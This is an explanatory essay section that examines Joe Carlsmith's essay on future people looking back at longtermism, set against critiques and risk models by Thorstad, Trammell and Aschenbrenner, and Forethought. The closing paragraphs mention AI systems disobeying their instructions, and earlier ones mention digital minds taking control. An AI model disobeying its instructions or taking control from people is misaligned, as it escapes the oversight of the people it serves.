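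*Is an intergenerational retrospective viewpoint effective in forming policy preferences* (Nakagawa, Kotani and colleagues, 2018) reports the second Kochi experiment, which was about public money. Nakagawa and colleagues divided 353 people into groups, some of which did the same exercise. Afterwards, 36.3 per cent of those who had looked back chose the more sustainable policy for the prefecture, compared with 13.5 per cent of the others. The exercise made no difference to their choices about national finances. Nakagawa and colleagues suspect that people become less willing to make sacrifices as the group that benefits gets larger. If concern for the future is already weaker for a country than for a prefecture, it may not extend to civilisations in other galaxies billions of years from now.

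The effect also depended on who was looking back. Nakagawa and colleagues measured critical thinking and generativity, an active concern for guiding and providing for the next generation. The exercise multiplied the odds of choosing the sustainable local policy by about six among people who scored high on both, but had no effect among people who scored low on both, even after a group discussion. Carlsmith similarly isn't sure that his own image "will land for anyone who didn't have that reaction in the first place", and says only that it makes a difference for him.

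### What readers reported

Readers' comments are anecdotes from people who chose to read a long essay about the far future, and most of the favourable ones don't settle Carlsmith's worry because they don't seem to come from people who would have said "meh". One person on the Effective Altruism Forum found the essay "quite poetic and moving" and copied a passage into a discussion of quotations that inspire people to help others. A commenter on LessWrong had sometimes felt the eyes of the future on our era before reading the essay.

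Another LessWrong commenter does come close. This reader thought everything in Carlsmith's picture appeared to be correct, but found the future he described grim. The commenter argued that if people still die after a hundred years, the universe ends for each of them at death, and the whole achievement means nothing to them personally. Carlsmith uses the hundred years only to convert a population into a number of lives, and he never says that people in his future must die so soon. Still, this reader accepted the facts and was left unmoved in the way Carlsmith had hoped to prevent.

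The best sign that the image can reach its intended audience comes from a short film based on the essay, "Sharing Reality with Walt Whitman" (2024). Michel Justen first heard "Crossing Brooklyn Ferry" in Carlsmith's essay and made the film while visiting New York a few weeks later. It sets scenes of Brooklyn to the poem and uses Carlsmith's audio. One viewer, who often found it "quite hard to emotionally connect with longtermist ideas despite seeing their rational appeal", said that the film had helped. The film relies heavily on Whitman, though, whose poems had no effect on the Forum reader who found the rest of the essay so moving.

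## What the essay's hope rests on

The hope in *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism* has three parts: a profoundly good future is possible, we are likely to get one, and the people living in it would feel some kinship with us. Carlsmith asserts the first part. He asks whether people much wiser than us could do something profoundly good on a cosmic scale, if they had the chance, and answers, "I think they would." He never says that we are likely to get such a future. He assumes that the future is very good in expectation, but a small chance of an enormously good outcome could be enough to make that true. He writes only that he has "some hope" of kinship.

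### Concrete and sublime Utopias

Carlsmith makes most of his case that a profoundly good future is possible in an essay about Utopia from January 2021, two months before this one. Following Nick Bostrom, he uses "Utopia" for any such future, and he insists that people could actually build one, just as laptops were possible before anyone invented them. He also thinks we underestimate how good it could be. He compares the best possible future to being awake, and today's world with its worst problems fixed to being asleep.

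A concrete Utopia describes the good future in specific and familiar terms. One of Carlsmith's friends hopes to spend it sitting on a giant pile of pizza, playing video games. Carlsmith's main complaint about such Utopias is that they are too small, though people often complain that they sound unappealing. He quotes Bostrom's joke about great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans, in which the apes list having a lot of bananas among the advantages. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes have missed nearly everything else about being human.

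A sublime Utopia avoids the apes' mistake by stressing how far the future lies beyond our understanding, but it risks having no content. Carlsmith compares a heaven where angels sing hymns and families reunite with one that consists of eternal union with God in perfect love. People who dislike hymns can object to the singing, but the union is so hard to picture that it is hard even to want it.

Carlsmith gives the idea of a sublime Utopia some content by starting from the best moments people have already had, such as moments of love, joy or beauty. These moments show that life can be at least that good. They happen in brains that run on about 20 watts and send signals at a few hundred metres per second at most, which is nowhere near any physical limit. Small changes in brain chemistry already dramatically change how good life feels, and the differences in brain structure between ants, mice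 and people are small compared with what physics allows. So Carlsmith concludes that a long and careful effort to explore what minds can be would find states far better than any human has known.

The start of this argument is about as close to proof as the subject allows. The rest is extrapolation, since nobody knows whether experience keeps getting better as minds become larger or faster. Carlsmith thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that human values are small, and we cannot care about anything much deeper than what we have now. He develops the argument only for individual experiences, though he thinks it could extend to relationships and communities. A civilisation would have to share out its good things and settle quarrels over them, and we can learn little about that from one person's best hour.

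People who have tried to build paradise have often committed atrocities. Carlsmith quotes the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that the rulers of paradise end up needing a small gulag beside it. Carlsmith answers that we shouldn't try to build Utopia now, or spend much time working out the details. He would leave that to a wiser and safer species, and have us keep the possibility open. Without a blueprint, nobody has an excuse to purge the people who don't fit it. But people who believe they are guarding the entire future might excuse nearly as much as those who believe they are building it. Carlsmith admits that some of the dangers of utopian thinking come with any belief that something is extremely important.

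### Flattery and neglect

In the last part of *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism*, Carlsmith considers what else future people would notice about longtermists. They would see the biases and mistakes, and how much of longtermism was "just a game, something social, fanciful, self-serving". They would also see that much, or perhaps all, of the work went into averting "catastrophes that were never going to happen" or into plans that were never going to succeed. If things had gone badly, they might find our hopes naive and sad, left over from "a time before it all went so much more deeply wrong", or there might be nobody to look back.

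Effort can be sensible even if it turns out to be wasted in this sense. Suppose a programme lowers the risk of catastrophe this century from 17 per cent to 16 per cent, which would be a spectacular success. Out of 100 equally likely histories, the programme saves humanity in one. Catastrophe happens anyway in 16, and humanity would have survived without the programme in the other 83. Even if survivors could work this out, they would find that they owed their existence to the programme in only one of the 84 histories in which humanity survives.

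This matters because the image flatters its most likely readers by casting them as the few who noticed. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who once wrote a book defending longtermism, became one of its harshest critics. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), published in the magazine Current Affairs four months after Carlsmith's essay, Torres attacks longtermism as a "secular religion" that serves the preferences of elites. Carlsmith's scene does resemble a last judgement in which the believers come out well.

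Carlsmith's warnings go some way towards answering this, because judges who can recognise self-serving motives would do more than admire us. He also doesn't limit the kinship he hopes for to longtermists. But in the scene itself, future people recognise longtermists for understanding what is at stake, before those longtermists have reduced any risk. A reader can enjoy that recognition without doing anything to earn it. Longtermism may be true even if it flatters the people who believe it, but the pleasure of imagining future gratitude is not evidence for it.

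Critics also object that longtermism neglects the needs of people alive now in favour of a vast imagined future. Torres told the magazine Farsight that longtermism "minimises and trivialises current-day suffering", and argued in *Against longtermism* that the view is dangerous because it puts humanity's supposed potential above all else. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) argues that longtermists let the number of future people "drown out current moral problems". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* replies that Torres often misrepresents the view and overlooks how much longtermists disagree with one another.

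Carlsmith sees no need for any "totalizing or inhuman response" to the size of the future, and his future people also see "everything else that mattered about our time". But his image of the whole 21st century as a seed, viewed from billions of years away, makes a famine in it hard to see. Many of the people who "barely noticed" the future had more immediate concerns, such as feeding their children.

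Carlsmith seems to feel the force of this himself. Looking back in 2025 on his years at Open Philanthropy, he remembered a dinner with colleagues who made global health grants, and how heavily they felt the decision about "real children who would live or die". He wrote that people who work on very broad risks easily lose emotional contact with the stakes, and that the dinner reminded him "of where every dollar that went to my work wasn't going". How much of that money should go to distant risks depends partly on how much good reducing them does, which depends on whether the danger ever passes.

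### If the danger never passes

Suppose that the risk of existential catastrophe stays at the same level, r, in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + … = (1 − r)/r

This is how Ord's one-in-six risk gives the figure of five centuries. Humanity would need a constant risk below one in a billion per century to last, on average, for the hundreds of billions of years that Carlsmith imagines.

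The philosopher David Thorstad uses this sum in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to argue that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to reduce it than they suppose. If every century is equally valuable, removing all of this century's risk raises the expected total from five centuries to six. If the risk were one in a thousand, removing it would raise the total from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, because when the risk is lower there is less of it to remove, but the expected future is longer. One more century of human life has great value, but not astronomical value. Lowering this century's risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

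Thorstad also tries assumptions that should help the longtermist. One is that later centuries are far more valuable than ours, with value growing as the square of the number of centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but nearly 50,000 times if it is 0.2 per cent. Another is that we can reduce the risk in every future century at once. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk is 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth for all time adds only five-ninths of one century's value.

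The gains become large if the danger is high now but soon drops to a very low level. The table shows Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20 per cent per century while the danger lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
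| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards. They should try hard to survive the weekend. If they faced the same risk every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

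Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to be brief. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. But a world government would protect only twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and longtermists need a much larger change than that. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at one in ten thousand. Engineered diseases and hostile AI could probably follow people to Mars. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility of advanced AI ending the danger, which is a large omission because Ord considers AI the biggest threat.

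Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, agree that if existential risk is high now, humanity can have a long future only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. It also has to fall fast enough. If it started at one in six per century and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If it fell only to one in seven, then one in eight, and so on, the chance of lasting a hundred centuries would be under 5 per cent, and the chance of lasting longer would shrink towards zero.

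Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the risk of catastrophe to fall quickly. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming a little more and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they become willing to give up more for safety. With good enough policy, the risk can rise as technology advances and later fall. Thorstad had criticised an earlier version by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the main source of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their new model withstands this criticism. Thorstad's other doubt, that each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others, is harder to answer, and they accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures could overturn their results.

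Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work also fits poorly with the future people's advice to "go slow". If the danger comes from remaining at a risky level of technology, getting through that period quickly is safer than stopping there. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the lowest-risk rate of technological growth is typically positive and may well be high. But this result concerns technology as a whole, so slowing one dangerous technology while safety research catches up could still make sense.

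One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's argument, asked readers whether, if they woke from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century, they would really expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st. Another commenter replied that the question takes survival for granted. If the risk had stayed at one in six per century, there would be less than a 3 per cent chance that anyone would still be around, so waking up at all would be good evidence that the risk had fallen. Carlsmith's look back is reassuring because it also takes survival for granted.

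Carlsmith assumes only that the future is very large in expectation, which can be true even if the danger is unlikely to pass. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk stays at one in six per century for two more centuries, then falls to one in a million. That possibility alone adds almost 7,000 centuries to the expected length of the future. So Thorstad's argument weakens the belief that humanity will probably have a long future more than it weakens Carlsmith's assumption. But that figure comes from multiplying a small probability by a very large number, and many readers already distrust such reasoning.

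### Can future people "just make a better one"?

Carlsmith tells readers who dislike a particular vision of the cosmic future that "future people can just make a better one". This is a good reply to someone who finds space travel or digital minds unappealing. But future people will make a better future only if they want to and nothing stops them.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a near-best future is a narrow target that people would be very unlikely to hit by accident. They compare futures by asking which gambles would be worth taking. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than getting the second for certain. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as what humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally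 well.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. This world could still fall far short of the best possible future. If the value of a civilisation grows with its size, one confined to our solar system might miss nearly all the value it could have had. Its citizens might own digital minds that deserved rights, or give digital minds the vote and lose control to them. They might fill the world with blissful machines when friendship and achievement also matter, or spend resources on rich human lives when only bliss matters. They might also approve of their world without ever noticing what was wrong with it.

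To illustrate how one flaw can do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as several factors multiplied together. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An exceptionally good future scores about 0.48, while one that is better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, or about 7 per cent as much.

If Carlsmith's future people are as wise as he supposes, the factors may not be independent, because people who understood what mattered would try to get all of them right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay, gives the example of aeroplanes, which are everywhere because people set out to build them, even though hardly any ways of shaping metal produce something that flies. Falling short of the best might also not be so terrible, since a future worth only a tiny fraction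 of the best could still be wildly better than today, as a participant notes in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*.

Carlsmith thinks the best future would surpass a repaired version of our world the way being awake surpasses being asleep. By that standard, the common-sense utopia might be a great disappointment. Its happy citizens could still look back at the 21st century with astonishment and feel close to the people who had worried about them. Carlsmith could infer from their gratitude that they were glad to exist, but not that they had the profoundly good future he hopes for.

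Carlsmith himself raised another doubt in July 2025, in the talk *Can goodness compete?* He argues that people or machines win competitions because they are powerful, and power is different from goodness. When competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race, he is fairly optimistic that the participants can agree to stop. He worries more about beings with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something good would fall behind, and couldn't bargain with the locusts, because the locusts want to burn galaxies.

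Carlsmith is unsure how bad a universe of such beings would be, since any mind intelligent enough to build spaceships may be conscious. But he thinks the best futures would require considerable control over competition, such as a ban on creating beings with locust-like values or limits on settling space. He finds such control frightening too, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. In 2021, he said that future people could do something profoundly good "if given the chance", and by 2025 he was asking whether they would get the chance and what they might have to do to keep it.

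### Carlsmith's later work on AI

Nearly everything Carlsmith posted on LessWrong between October 2024 and September 2025 was about AI. He was due to join Anthropic in mid-November 2025 to help design the constitution for its AI model, Claude. This document describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Carlsmith expected such documents to matter more as AI gained influence. He acknowledged the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems disobeying their instructions, and that better instructions might do little to prevent this. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world overall, but was less sure of this than he would have liked.

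In March 2026, writing in a personal capacity, Carlsmith argued for making it possible to slow AI development when safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligent AI. In his example, the risk of extinction is at least 50 per cent if one rushes ahead alone, but 10 per cent if both go slowly. Each country might then prefer to go slowly as long as the other does, even without an enforceable agreement. Where countries do need enforcement, he worries most that it could put too much power in too few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage.
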